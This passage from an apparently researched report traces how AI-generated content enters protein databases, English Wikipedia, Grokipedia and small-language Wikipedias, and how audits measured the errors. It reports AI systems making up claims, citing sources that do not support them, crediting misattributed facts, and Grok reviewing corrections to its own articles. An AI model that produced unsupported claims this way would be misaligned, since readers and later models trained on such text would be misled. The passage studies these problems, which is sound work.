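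When Gane described the system in 2022, the score did not appear on a protein's UniProt page. To see it, users had to open a separate online notebook, which also listed the ten most probable names. If those names broadly agree, the prediction is more credible. A second notebook searches for the predicted name on the protein's own UniProt page and on the pages of related proteins. This check is useful only if the related proteins did not get their names from the same source.

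In the developers' evaluation, ProtNLM's name matched the one in UniProt exactly 57% of the time. Curators examined a sample of the remaining cases, and from their judgements the developers estimated that another 35% of all names were correct. The evidence neither supported nor contradicted the last 8%.

These results come from proteins that already had names. The test set of 18.3 million is far too large to have come mainly from Swiss-Prot, so an exact match often means only that ProtNLM agreed with other software. The proteins UniProt wanted named were also harder, since its other systems had failed to name them. Elena Speretta, a curator who helped evaluate the model, told EMBL-EBI that very little is known about many of these proteins, though she found the names "overall remarkably good".

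Durairaj and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe*, looked for signs of hallucination in the first release. They reasoned that a model would give widely varying names to proteins from completely new families because it had no basis for naming them. They compared groups of related proteins with no known function to groups with well-known functions. Names varied little within either kind of group, but significantly more where the function was unknown. This is consistent with hallucination but does not show which names are wrong.

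*Functional annotation of a divergent genome* compared ProtNLM's predictions with annotations based on sequence, predicted structure and manual review, for an organism only distantly related to well-studied species. The two agreed for 42% of the genes and appeared to differ for 33%, or 1,009 genes. For 639 of these, ProtNLM's prediction scored below 0.2, too low to enter UniProt. For the other 370, the reviewers had found no function, so they had little to check ProtNLM's prediction against.

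Predicted structures offer a more independent check. ProtNLM's developers predicted the three-dimensional shapes of about 1,500 uncharacterized proteins that the model had named Cas9, after the DNA-cutting protein used in gene editing, and searched for similar shapes among experimentally determined structures. Of the 100 proteins whose names the model was most confident about, 68 resembled Cas9 and 16 resembled related proteins. The names of the other 16 may have been wrong. Cas9 is a large and distinctive protein, so the result may not apply to enzymes that differ by a few amino acids.

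None of these comparisons gives an error rate for the names in TrEMBL. Measuring one would require laboratory tests on a representative sample, like those Rembeza and Engqvist ran for a single enzyme class.

UniProt is selective about the model predictions it accepts. It once invited developers to predict which parts of proteins bind metals, because only 3% of its unreviewed proteins had such annotations, compared with about 17% of its curated ones. Several groups took part, and every group's predictions contained many false positives.

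### Checking 453 predictions in *E. coli*

Biologists have examined another network's output much more closely. In 2023 Kim and colleagues used DeepECtransformer, a network trained on UniProt data, to assign complete EC numbers to more than 450 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function. According to an article on analytik.news, the system combines deep learning with a module that compares related sequences. Kim and colleagues tested three of the predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were right.

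One of the three was YciO, which the network had given the function of TsaC, an enzyme that begins a chemical modification of transfer RNA, the molecule that brings amino acids to a growing protein. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) recounts that Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and recognised that the prediction was wrong. *E. coli* cannot live without the gene for TsaC, even when it has the gene for YciO. If the two proteins did the same job, YciO should be able to replace TsaC.

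The laboratory test may have been sound. YciO carried out TsaC's reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC does, and a protein that can carry out a reaction is not necessarily responsible for it in a living cell. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard et al., 2025) suggests that YciO's weak activity is left over from a common ancestor.

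De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues went on to check all 453 predictions against several databases and the published literature.

| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than UniProt's existing label | 27 |
| Correct, and supported by papers that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
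| Wrong, with the same label repeated on several proteins | 126 |

About 54% of the predictions were wrong and 37% were correct, but only three of the correct ones gave UniProt's users new information. In 121 cases, the network gave the same EC number that UniProt listed in August 2024. For 87% of these, the number was already in the UniProt release that Kim and colleagues used to build their training data, so the network had probably just reproduced an answer from that data.

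Some of the errors would be obvious to a specialist. The network labelled one *E. coli* protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, but the bacterium does not produce mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes needed to make it. In other cases, *E. coli* was already known to have a different enzyme for the function the network had assigned, and mutants without that enzyme could not perform the function.

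Kim and colleagues deliberately chose proteins that nobody understood, so the 54% is not an error rate for ordinary proteins. But it suggests what can happen when a network labels proteins that other methods have left unlabeled, which is how UniProt uses ProtNLM. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues could catch so many errors because biologists have studied *E. coli* for decades. Similar errors in a little-studied soil microbe would be much harder to spot.

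De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues do not report that UniProt adopted any of these wrong labels. ProtNLM's names did enter the database, but none of the studies above checked them as thoroughly, so neither case shows that a large number of errors entered it.

### Why the same labels keep coming back

The network labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, enzymes that help bacteria respond to their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles a known histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight of them do something else. The repeated use of the label would not have been suspicious on its own, since *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases.

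De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think that the network fell back on labels that were common in its training data. In probability terms, a classifier's estimate depends on two quantities:

P(label | sequence) ∝ P(label) × P(sequence | label)

P(label) is the label's share of the training data, and P(sequence | label) measures how well the sequence fits that label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of the training proteins are histidine kinases and 0.1% make mycothiol. If an unfamiliar sequence fits both labels equally badly, P(sequence | label) is the same for both, so "histidine kinase" is 30 times more probable, whereas a similarity search would find no match.

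A network does not have to assign a label in such cases. DeepECtransformer calculates a separate probability for each label, so its developers could withhold any label whose probability falls below a cutoff. This works only if the probabilities are realistic for unfamiliar proteins, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues list poor estimates of uncertainty among the likely causes of the errors.

They also estimated how much each amino acid influenced the network's predictions. A few positions stood out in correct predictions, often ones known to matter for the enzyme's reaction, but hardly any stood out in wrong predictions. This is what one would expect if the network was relying mostly on how common the labels were when it made those errors. The results are averages over many proteins, so they cannot explain any particular error.

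In 42 other cases, the network confused a protein with a relative that has a different function. For example, it correctly recognised one protein as a sugar kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a sugar, but named a sugar that another *E. coli* enzyme acts on. Only the last of the EC number's four parts was wrong. Similarity software had made many such errors long before, as Schnoes and colleagues found.

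### Have later models learned the names?

ProtNLM's names have spread beyond UniProt. MaizeGDB, a maize genetics database, offers files of ProtNLM names for maize genes, taken from the 2022 predictions. MaizeGDB identifies the source of the names in the files, but unless it updates the files, they will still include any names that UniProt has since withdrawn.

UniProt also lets users list the names that came from ProtNLM. Pfam went further by publishing similar predictions in a separate supplement, Pfam-N, which users can leave out if they don't want them. Pfam-N had grown to 5.2 million protein sequences by the update that EMBL describes. With TrEMBL, a developer has to check the source of each name, and that information is easily lost when someone turns the database into training data.

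Yin, Zhou and colleagues (*Multi-Modal CLIP-Informed Protein Editing*, 2024) built one such dataset for ProtET, a model that edits protein sequences according to written instructions. They downloaded 251 million TrEMBL entries and all of Swiss-Prot in January 2024, when TrEMBL contained millions of ProtNLM names. They kept five text fields for each protein: its name, function, location in the cell, biological processes, and similarity to other proteins. None of these fields records who or what chose the name.

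The ProtET team kept every Swiss-Prot entry but filtered TrEMBL. It removed the 167.6 million proteins at the two lowest of UniProt's five evidence levels and required annotation coverage of at least 40%, which apparently means that at least two of the five fields had to contain text. About 68 million pairs of proteins and descriptions remained, and the team used those from TrEMBL to train ProtET to relate sequences to text.

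Neither filter deals with AI-written names directly. The evidence levels that Yin and colleagues list are UniProt's grades for the evidence that a protein exists, not the evidence for its name. A protein can reach the second-highest level because researchers have detected the RNA that encodes it, even if nobody knows what the protein does.

The filters probably removed most of the ProtNLM names, because proteins that UniProt's other systems could not annotate would often have a low evidence level and little text apart from the name. But an entry with RNA evidence, a ProtNLM name and a predicted location in the cell would pass both filters, so some of the names probably remained. Yin and colleagues do not mention ProtNLM, so it is an inference that ProtET was trained on these names. There is even less evidence that ProtET learned a particular wrong name.

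The usual tests might not reveal that a model has learned errors from a database. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (2025) reports significant data leakage in the benchmarks for models that describe proteins in words, meaning that test information was also available in training. A model can then score well by remembering database text, and where that text is wrong, it scores higher by repeating the error than by correcting it.

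Newer datasets can make the source easier to trace. *bioreason pro v2* has fields for each entry's review status and source UniProt release. A developer could use the review status to train only on reviewed proteins, but would lose most of the data.

ProtNLM could also be trained on its own output. The names in its original training set date from 2021, before ProtNLM had produced any, but a version trained on a newer copy of TrEMBL could learn from names the first version assigned. Gane's stricter selection rules might prevent this, but Gane does not say in the interview whether they exclude ProtNLM's names.

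### Predicted structures as training data

Researchers have deliberately trained one protein structure model on another's predictions. Determining the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into by experiment is slow and expensive. The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of experimental structures, contained about 160,000 in May 2020. The public database of predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure model, has 214 million.

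AlphaFold estimates how reliable each part of a predicted structure is, so users can set aside the doubtful parts. When researchers grouped the structures in AlphaFold's database by similar shape, they left out about 13 million low-confidence ones, according to *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods*.

ProstT5, a model that converts amino-acid sequences into simplified descriptions of their shape, was trained on data selected even more strictly. According to Levy Karin and Steinegger, its developers chose 17 million varied, high-quality predictions, about 8% of the AlphaFold database. A program called Foldseek turned each structure into a string in a 20-letter alphabet, where each letter describes how an amino acid is positioned relative to a close neighbour. The developers then hid some of the letters in both the amino-acid and structure strings and trained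 the model to fill them in.

The resulting model can prepare all of an organism's proteins for a structural search 400 to 4,000 times faster than AlphaFold. It performs worse than the model it started from on some other tasks, such as predicting where in the cell a protein belongs, but that doesn't show that AlphaFold's errors caused the decline.

ProstT5 was trained on predictions from another model, AlphaFold. Levy Karin and Steinegger do not trace any specific AlphaFold error into ProstT5, so this is not a documented closed loop. Errors could still have entered the training data, because selecting predictions by AlphaFold's confidence score removes only the errors that scored low.

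AlphaFold's confidence estimates are a better basis for selecting training data than ProtNLM's scores. AlphaFold learned to estimate its accuracy by comparing its predictions with experimental structures, while ProtNLM's scores depend on names that mostly came from software. Levy Karin and Steinegger expect databases of good predictions to drive the next generation of tools, and they say these databases could include written descriptions of proteins.

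## English Wikipedia and Grokipedia: AI text with and without volunteer editors

People paste chatbot output into English Wikipedia, which developers also use to train chatbots. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Wikipedia was one of five datasets used to train GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and that a well-known translation test takes its sentences from the site. Wikipedia's volunteers can remove a bad sentence if they notice it. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, covers many of the same subjects without volunteer editors. Its articles come from xAI's language model, Grok, which also accepts or rejects readers' corrections.

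AI text gets into Wikipedia in several ways. New editors paste in chatbot answers, often meaning well. People who want to promote a business or plant a hoax can produce a plausible article with very little work, and some paid translators run articles through a chatbot. Occasionally, no person may be involved. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes TomWikiAssist, a suspected bot that wrote several articles and edited others in early March 2026. Most edits go live at once, so a false sentence stays in an article until someone removes it.

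### What Wiki Education found in its own articles

Wiki Education is a nonprofit that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, mostly through university courses. It brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%, all dating from after ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

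Invented references were expected, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

A program that only checks whether references exist would therefore have passed most of these articles, as would the audit by Zhao and colleagues, which counted references to works that don't exist. A claim that fails verification can still be true but cite the wrong source, and Wiki Education did not work out how many of the claims were wrong.

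The audit also has no baseline, because the staff did not check a sample of unflagged articles in the same way. People misremember what they read, cite the wrong page, or move a sentence away from its footnote, so some of the 178 articles would probably have failed even if people had written every word. The reviewers also knew that Pangram had flagged each article, which may have made them stricter. So the two-thirds figure doesn't show how much chatbots increased the failure rate. To measure that, reviewers would have to check flagged and unflagged articles by similar editors without knowing which were which. Even so, ordinary carelessness is unlikely to explain an article in which almost no citation supports its sentence.

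Cleaning up the articles took far longer than writing them. Staff moved recent work back to draft pages, cut some articles down to a few lines and proposed others for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then cancelled several of the proposed deletions, even though Wiki Education considered the content entirely hallucinated. Pangram later flagged a handful of drafts because the participants had started by copying an AI-written section of an existing Wikipedia article. Wiki Education does not trace any particular false claim through these copies.

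From the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram in near real time and sent an automatic email whenever Pangram flagged an edit. It supported 6,357 new editors that term. Based on the earlier trend, it had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles, but only 5% had a live edit flagged. Of 1,406 alerts, 314 concerned live articles, and most of the rest came from early exercises and drafts.

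Wiki Education's mid-year update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the share of student work flagged by Pangram peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. This is higher than the 5% for autumn because it includes drafts and counts pieces of work rather than people.

The fall is encouraging, but there was no comparison group of students who got no emails, and the 25% was only a projection. Some participants may also have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education has no good way of counting what Pangram misses. When Pangram flags a live edit, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the participant can do that, the text can go back even if AI wrote it, so this check doesn't depend on Pangram being right about who wrote the text.

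### Paid translation

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models, and its job advertisement claimed more than 1,500 published articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found similar errors in several. Some had swapped sources or added sentences without sources. In an article on the French Senate election of 1879, whole paragraphs cited unrelated sources. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book for the family's origin, but that page does not discuss the family.

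Lebleu went through the translations in the order they were listed rather than picking out bad ones, but a few articles are too few to estimate an error rate. The source of each mistake is also uncertain. The chatbot is the most likely cause, because translating an article faithfully does not require changing its sources. But people chose the articles, pasted the text and edited the results, and 404 Media does not describe any chatbot log that would separate their errors from the model's.

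OKA advertised the job at $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. At 40 hours, that allows two to eight hours per article. Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that there is no fixed quota and that translators must check their text against the cited sources. He acknowledged that errors occur and said that some of the worst cases came from people who produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked.

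Wikipedia's editors did not ban the project. Under the rule they adopted, an OKA translator who has received four warnings for failed verification within six months will be blocked after one more failure, and editors may then delete that person's work without checking every sentence. OKA now has translators run each finished draft through a second language model to look for differences from the original. Zimmermann called the first results highly effective but gave 404 Media no figures. This comparison could catch a swapped source but not a bad citation already in the original article.

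English Wikipedia at least had enough editors to notice the problem, which many of the smaller language editions do not.

### Rat livers and Disney films

In March 2026 a contributor to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for one another, searched Wikipedia for irrelevant citations to papers in PubMed, a biomedical index. Every paper in PubMed has a number, and searching for very low numbers turned up many absurd citations. The article on Amazon Alexa cited a paper on how a carnivorous sea snail secretes sulfuric acid, "History of Tokyo" cited one on a bacterial enzyme, and a list of Disney television films cited research on rat livers. The contributor blamed ChatGPT, theorizing that it adds PubMed links because it treats them as a standard part of a Wikipedia article.

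Other editors refuted this in the comments within hours. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so they could look up when someone had added a citation. The citation to the rat-liver paper dated from 2020, and an equally irrelevant one in "Air pollution in Delhi" from 2019, both before ChatGPT existed.

Most of the citations probably came from a fault in VisualEditor, Wikipedia's word-processor-style editing tool, which has a box that turns a web address, book number or PubMed number into a finished reference. According to a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikipedia's bug tracker, new editors often typed "1" or "2" into the box, presumably to reuse the article's first or second reference. The software treated the digit as a PubMed number and inserted the matching paper. Wikipedia's guide to AI writing dates the problem to between 2018 and 2023.

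Chatbots could still have caused some of the later ones. One editor suggested sorting the whole list by date, but nobody in the discussion reported doing so. Another editor, who tracks which words are typical of AI-written articles, noted that PubMed numbers are much more common in older, human-written text, the opposite of what the ChatGPT theory predicts.

The episode shows that a citation's strangeness is not a reliable sign of its origin. One commenter had long suspected that people had written some of the articles deleted as AI-written because their sources were nonsense. The episode also shows the limits of volunteer review. A citation to a paper on rat livers stayed in a list of Disney films for about six years, and a bad citation that matched the article's subject would be harder to spot.

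### Rules against AI text

Volunteers began to organise against AI text in late 2023, when they formed WikiProject AI Cleanup. Lebleu, a founder, says in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that a few editors noticed unnatural prose, reproduced the style with ChatGPT, and used its catchphrases to find more such text. The group keeps a public list of suspect articles and publishes a guide to the signs of AI writing. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, the guide warns that people sometimes write this way too and that detection software cannot replace human judgment.

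A chatbot can write an article in seconds, but deleting one normally takes a week of discussion. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* describes a rule from August 2025 that lets administrators skip the discussion for articles that are obviously machine-generated and unchecked. The rule relies on visible signs, so it suits crude cases, but the articles that Wiki Education reviewed mostly cited real, relevant sources and looked acceptable at first glance.

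A short guideline followed on 24 November 2025. As quoted by Willison (2025), it said only that people should not use language models to write new articles from scratch, which left additions to existing articles uncovered. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a broader one, after a discussion in which more than 40 of them took part and most were in favour. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

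- **Copyediting.** Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
- **Translation.** Editors may use a model to translate from another language's Wikipedia. They have to know that language well enough to confirm the translation, and must also check the original's sources.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a slightly later version of the guideline, which narrows the first exception to "basic copyedits". The guideline urges caution because a model asked to improve a sentence may change its meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it. Such an edit would introduce a failed verification. The translation exception permits the same kind of work that went wrong at OKA, but makes one person responsible for checking it.

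David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the rule isn't strict enough. Enforcing it may be the bigger problem. Editors cannot see how someone produced a paragraph. Under the guideline, style alone does not justify sanctions, and editors should check whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies, which usually means reading the sources. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that complaints about AI text were already overwhelming editors before the rule passed.

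The only before-and-after figures come from Wiki Education and concern its own emails and training, which began months before the March guideline. Nobody has published comparable figures for Wikipedia as a whole, so the effect of the sitewide rules is unknown.

### Estimating the share of affected text

Huang and colleagues estimated how much language models have influenced Wikipedia's prose, without trying to identify particular AI-written articles. They relied on chatbots' overuse of certain words, such as "crucial" and "additionally". These words should become more common across the site if editors paste in more chatbot text.

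The team chose eight subject areas, from art to sports, with between about 31,000 and 55,000 articles in each, and collected the articles as they stood on 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025. To measure which words a model favours, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, revise passages from Wikipedia's best articles. Suppose that revision increases a word's frequency by a proportion *r*, and that a share *η* of all text has gone through such a revision. A word that used to have frequency *f* should then have frequency

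*f*(1 + *ηr*)

For example, take a word that used to occur 100 times per million words and occurs 150 times after GPT-4o-mini revises the text, so that *r* is 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) If the word now occurs 100.5 times per million in the real Wikipedia, *η* is 0.5 / (100 × 0.5), or 1%. One word would be far too noisy, so the researchers combined many, using the value of *η* that best fits all of them:

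*η* = Σ(*g* − *f*)*fr* / Σ(*fr*)²

Here *g* is a word's current frequency, and *f* is its average from 2018 to 2020. The team also subtracted the pre-ChatGPT trend, since Wikipedia's vocabulary was already changing.

The result was about 1% in some subject areas, though it varied with the choice of words and articles. It is an average over text that people mostly wrote before ChatGPT existed, so the share among newly written sentences could be much higher. The result is therefore compatible with Wiki Education's figure of 6% for new articles. People may pick up chatbot vocabulary without using a chatbot, and the method would miss AI text in an unusual style. Its main limitation is that it measures only style and does not check whether the sentences are true.

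The data end in January 2025, before Wiki Education's flag rate peaked and Wikipedia adopted any of the rules above, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to the end of 2026.

### Simulated effects on translation tests and retrieval

Huang and colleagues also simulated what might happen if AI text became common in material that researchers take from Wikipedia. Their first experiment used Flores, a set of Wikipedia sentences with translations into many languages. Researchers score translation programs by how closely their output matches those translations. The team kept the English sentences, replaced the translations in 11 languages with GPT-4o-mini's, and scored several programs again.

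Most scores went up, and some rankings changed. In French, a program from Facebook scored 87.04 on the original test, slightly below the 88.39 of one from the Helsinki-NLP group. On the altered test, Facebook's program scored 96.75 and Helsinki's 89.40. Neither program had improved, but Facebook's output was closer to GPT-4o-mini's wording and so scored higher on the altered test.

This is a real danger for anyone who builds a new test from recent web text, but the simulation is extreme. It replaced every reference translation, whereas the same paper estimates the influence on Wikipedia at around 1%. The existing Flores test remains as reliable as before because it is a fixed collection.

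The second experiment tested retrieval on articles from Wikinews, a sister site of Wikipedia. The researchers had language models write more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions about the articles. They used three versions of the collection: the originals, a revision by GPT-4o-mini and a revision by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each question, a search program found the three most relevant passages and gave them to a model, which chose an answer.

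Revision by GPT-4o-mini made little difference to accuracy, but revision by Gemini 1.5 clearly lowered it. In one case, the original article said that President Macron of France had questioned how Ukraine could protect Kharkiv. The revised version put this in a sentence that also mentioned the United Kingdom, and the system chose the United Kingdom. The newer Gemini 3 lowered accuracy less than Gemini 1.5 did, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

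The questions came from the original articles, so a revision that dropped a detail could lower the score even if the revised text was accurate. The test therefore measures lost information much more than invented information. It also covers only retrieval. Huang and colleagues did not train a model on the revised text, so their experiments do not show whether a model would learn errors from Wikipedia.

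### How Grokipedia works

Musk argues for Grokipedia on the grounds that Wikipedia's volunteers are biased. He called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that the new site would aim for the whole truth. A language model can also write and update articles on a scale that volunteers can't match, and Grokipedia grew from about 885,000 articles at launch to more than 5.6 million by early 2026. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) also credits the site with adding detail and context that Wikipedia lacks. Musk has admitted that it still needs a lot of improvement.

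Four days after Grokipedia's launch, Musk said the team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and make changes to them. Some articles are nearly verbatim copies with a credit to Wikipedia, while Grok rewrote others from scratch. Apart from what it copied, Grokipedia's text is AI-written by design, so authorship is much easier to establish than on Wikipedia, where it takes a detector or an editor's admission. The journalist Jason Koebler found pages containing the phrase "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", apparently left over from Grok's instructions to itself.

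Readers cannot edit a Grokipedia article directly, but they can submit a correction through a form, which Grok approves or rejects. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that Grok once settled most submissions within minutes. Grok also submits suggestions itself. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found that these began to outnumber suggestions from people in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total.

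DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that no article text had changed after 24 April 2026. The form still accepted corrections, and 13,002 were waiting when the two researchers looked, according to PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24, leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck*. Updates did not resume until September, as CHIP Online reported at the end of that month in *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). For about five months, people who found errors in Grokipedia articles about themselves could not get them fixed on the site.

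Wikipedia's volunteers can be slow, as in the rat liver case, but a similar halt would require thousands of them to stop work at once.

### What the audits of Grokipedia measured

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the entire site, within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia. They split each article into overlapping passages and used a language model to score how similar the passages were in meaning. The 56% of articles that credited Wikipedia had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, while the rest averaged 0.77. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but did this research independently.

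A score like this can't prove copying, because two independent articles about the same power station will also resemble each other. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India provides better evidence. Its opening contains the ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and so does Wikipedia's. Like the misspelled "Putaitve" in the protein databases, the phrase is too odd for two writers to have produced independently. Grokipedia's article does not credit Wikipedia. Across the site, only about one citation in 100,000 leads to Wikipedia or one of its sister projects.

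For sourcing, the researchers used a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain of frequently discussed sources and how far to trust them.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for Grokipedia articles without a Wikipedia credit | 0.9% | 11.7% |

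Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These numbers are tiny for a site of Grokipedia's size. Its articles also have about twice as many citations as Wikipedia's, which alone makes an article more likely to include at least one bad source. Musk's supporters could fairly object to judging Grokipedia's sources by Wikipedia's own list. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings, and Grokipedia again scored worse.

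Two audits differ on Grokipedia's use of academic sources, but both could be right. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia relies on them more heavily than Wikipedia does, since 19 of its 100 most-cited websites are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), the second audit, found that academic works make up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations. It classified the citations themselves and studied different articles, first the 1,000 that Wikipedia's editors had revised most often and later 200 on core topics. Wikipedia's articles on such subjects are probably unusually scholarly. The second audit also found fewer citations per 1,000 words in Grokipedia, which is consistent with the first audit because Grokipedia's articles are so much longer.

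Neither audit checked whether the cited pages support the claims, which is where Wiki Education found most of the problems. For Grokipedia, there are only individual examples of unsupported claims. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist matched Wikipedia's except for an added line about the death of Feist's father in May 2021. The cited source was an article from 2017, which can't support the line even if the line is true.

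Some people have traced errors that concern them. Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found two Grokipedia articles about himself, one of which mixed his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. The model seems to have made this error itself, since a source is unlikely to have made the same mistake. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, complains of an article that accused her former team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She calls this a hallucination but traces the claim to a commentator who had spread it earlier. Grok's error here was to rely on a bad source for a falsehood that a person had made up.

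No study has compared the accuracy of the two encyclopedias on a random sample of claims. The audits give good reason to expect more unsupported statements in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, but they do not show how many more.

### Grokipedia in other companies' chatbots

Other chatbots were citing Grokipedia within three months of its launch. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often cited it. The Verge reported the same month that Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity also used it, mainly for obscure or very specific questions. Few other pages cover such questions, and readers are least likely to notice mistakes in the answers.

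These cases all involve retrieval, which can change quickly. Grokipedia's visibility in Google's results, including AI Overviews, dropped sharply in early February. But during the freeze, between April and September, a search system that still used the site could keep finding a false statement that its subject had already reported.

Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source, partly because of circular sourcing. So much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia that citing it could make a Wikipedia error look independently confirmed. Grok could also have copied AI errors from Wikipedia if an editor had pasted a chatbot's false claim into a popular article before October 2025. Nobody has documented such a case, and the new student articles that Wiki Education checked are unlikely examples, because Grokipedia started with the most-read articles.

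No developer, including xAI, is known to have said that it trains models on Grokipedia. In a Lawfare discussion in August 2026, DiResta still treated it as an open question whether such content enters training data. It would be easy to include, because Triedman and Mantzarlis published their copy of the site as a public dataset for researchers, and web crawls may also have collected the pages. The licence on Grok's articles permits research use, and commercial use within xAI's rules.

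Testing whether a model has learned from Grokipedia would require an error that the model is unlikely to make on its own or learn from another source. Adair's merged biography is a weak candidate, because any model might confuse two people with the same name. The typo about the power station is also unsuitable, because a model could have learned it from Wikipedia.

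## Machine-translated Wikipedias in small languages

English Wikipedia had enough editors to catch the swapped sources in OKA's translations. The Greenlandic edition had one active administrator, and almost none of the people who wrote for it could read what they had added. Roughly 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to the edition in two decades.

MIT Technology Review told the edition's story in September 2025. The site had grown to some 1,500 articles, almost all by enthusiasts from elsewhere who did not speak the language, and more and more of them were pasting in the output of translation programs. The articles contained elementary grammar mistakes and words that mean nothing in Greenlandic. One gave Canada 41 inhabitants. (Canada has about 41 million, so the program probably lost the word "million".)

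Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic in Copenhagen, took over as administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything. New machine translations kept arriving, and hardly any Greenlanders wrote replacements. On 12 September 2025 the Language Committee, the Wikimedia body that decides whether to open or close language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition.

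According to the decision reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, experimental Greenlandic translators and, more recently, "AI tools like Google Translate" produced text that was often nonsense and could misrepresent the language. The decision also lists reasons that have little to do with AI: the edition had no real community, had barely grown in five years, and seemed unpopular in Greenland. The edition might well have closed even without machine translation.

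### Other small editions

MIT Technology Review also reported that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know their editions well, but these figures are impressions rather than counts. The magazine itself examined the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. The machine-translated share of the text could be much lower, since a single such paragraph is enough for a page to count.

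Nobody has a comparable figure for all the small editions, because machine translation is hard to detect automatically. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) used two standard cleaning steps to remove characters from the wrong writing system and duplicate or near-duplicate articles from every edition except English. Together, the steps removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, since most of the deleted articles were short. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which consisted of a single word meaning "reference".

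Most of this is the work of bots, simple programs that fill in a template for every village or region in a list. Template text is repetitive, but its grammar can be perfectly good if a speaker wrote the template. The Signpost reviewed a study in which the Low German edition grew from 27,342 articles in 2018 to 85,467 in 2021 while the number of administrators stayed at four. Bots had written more than half the articles in nearly all the minority-language editions the study examined. (The reviewer learned afterwards that the study's publisher has a reputation as predatory, but still thought the work had merit.)

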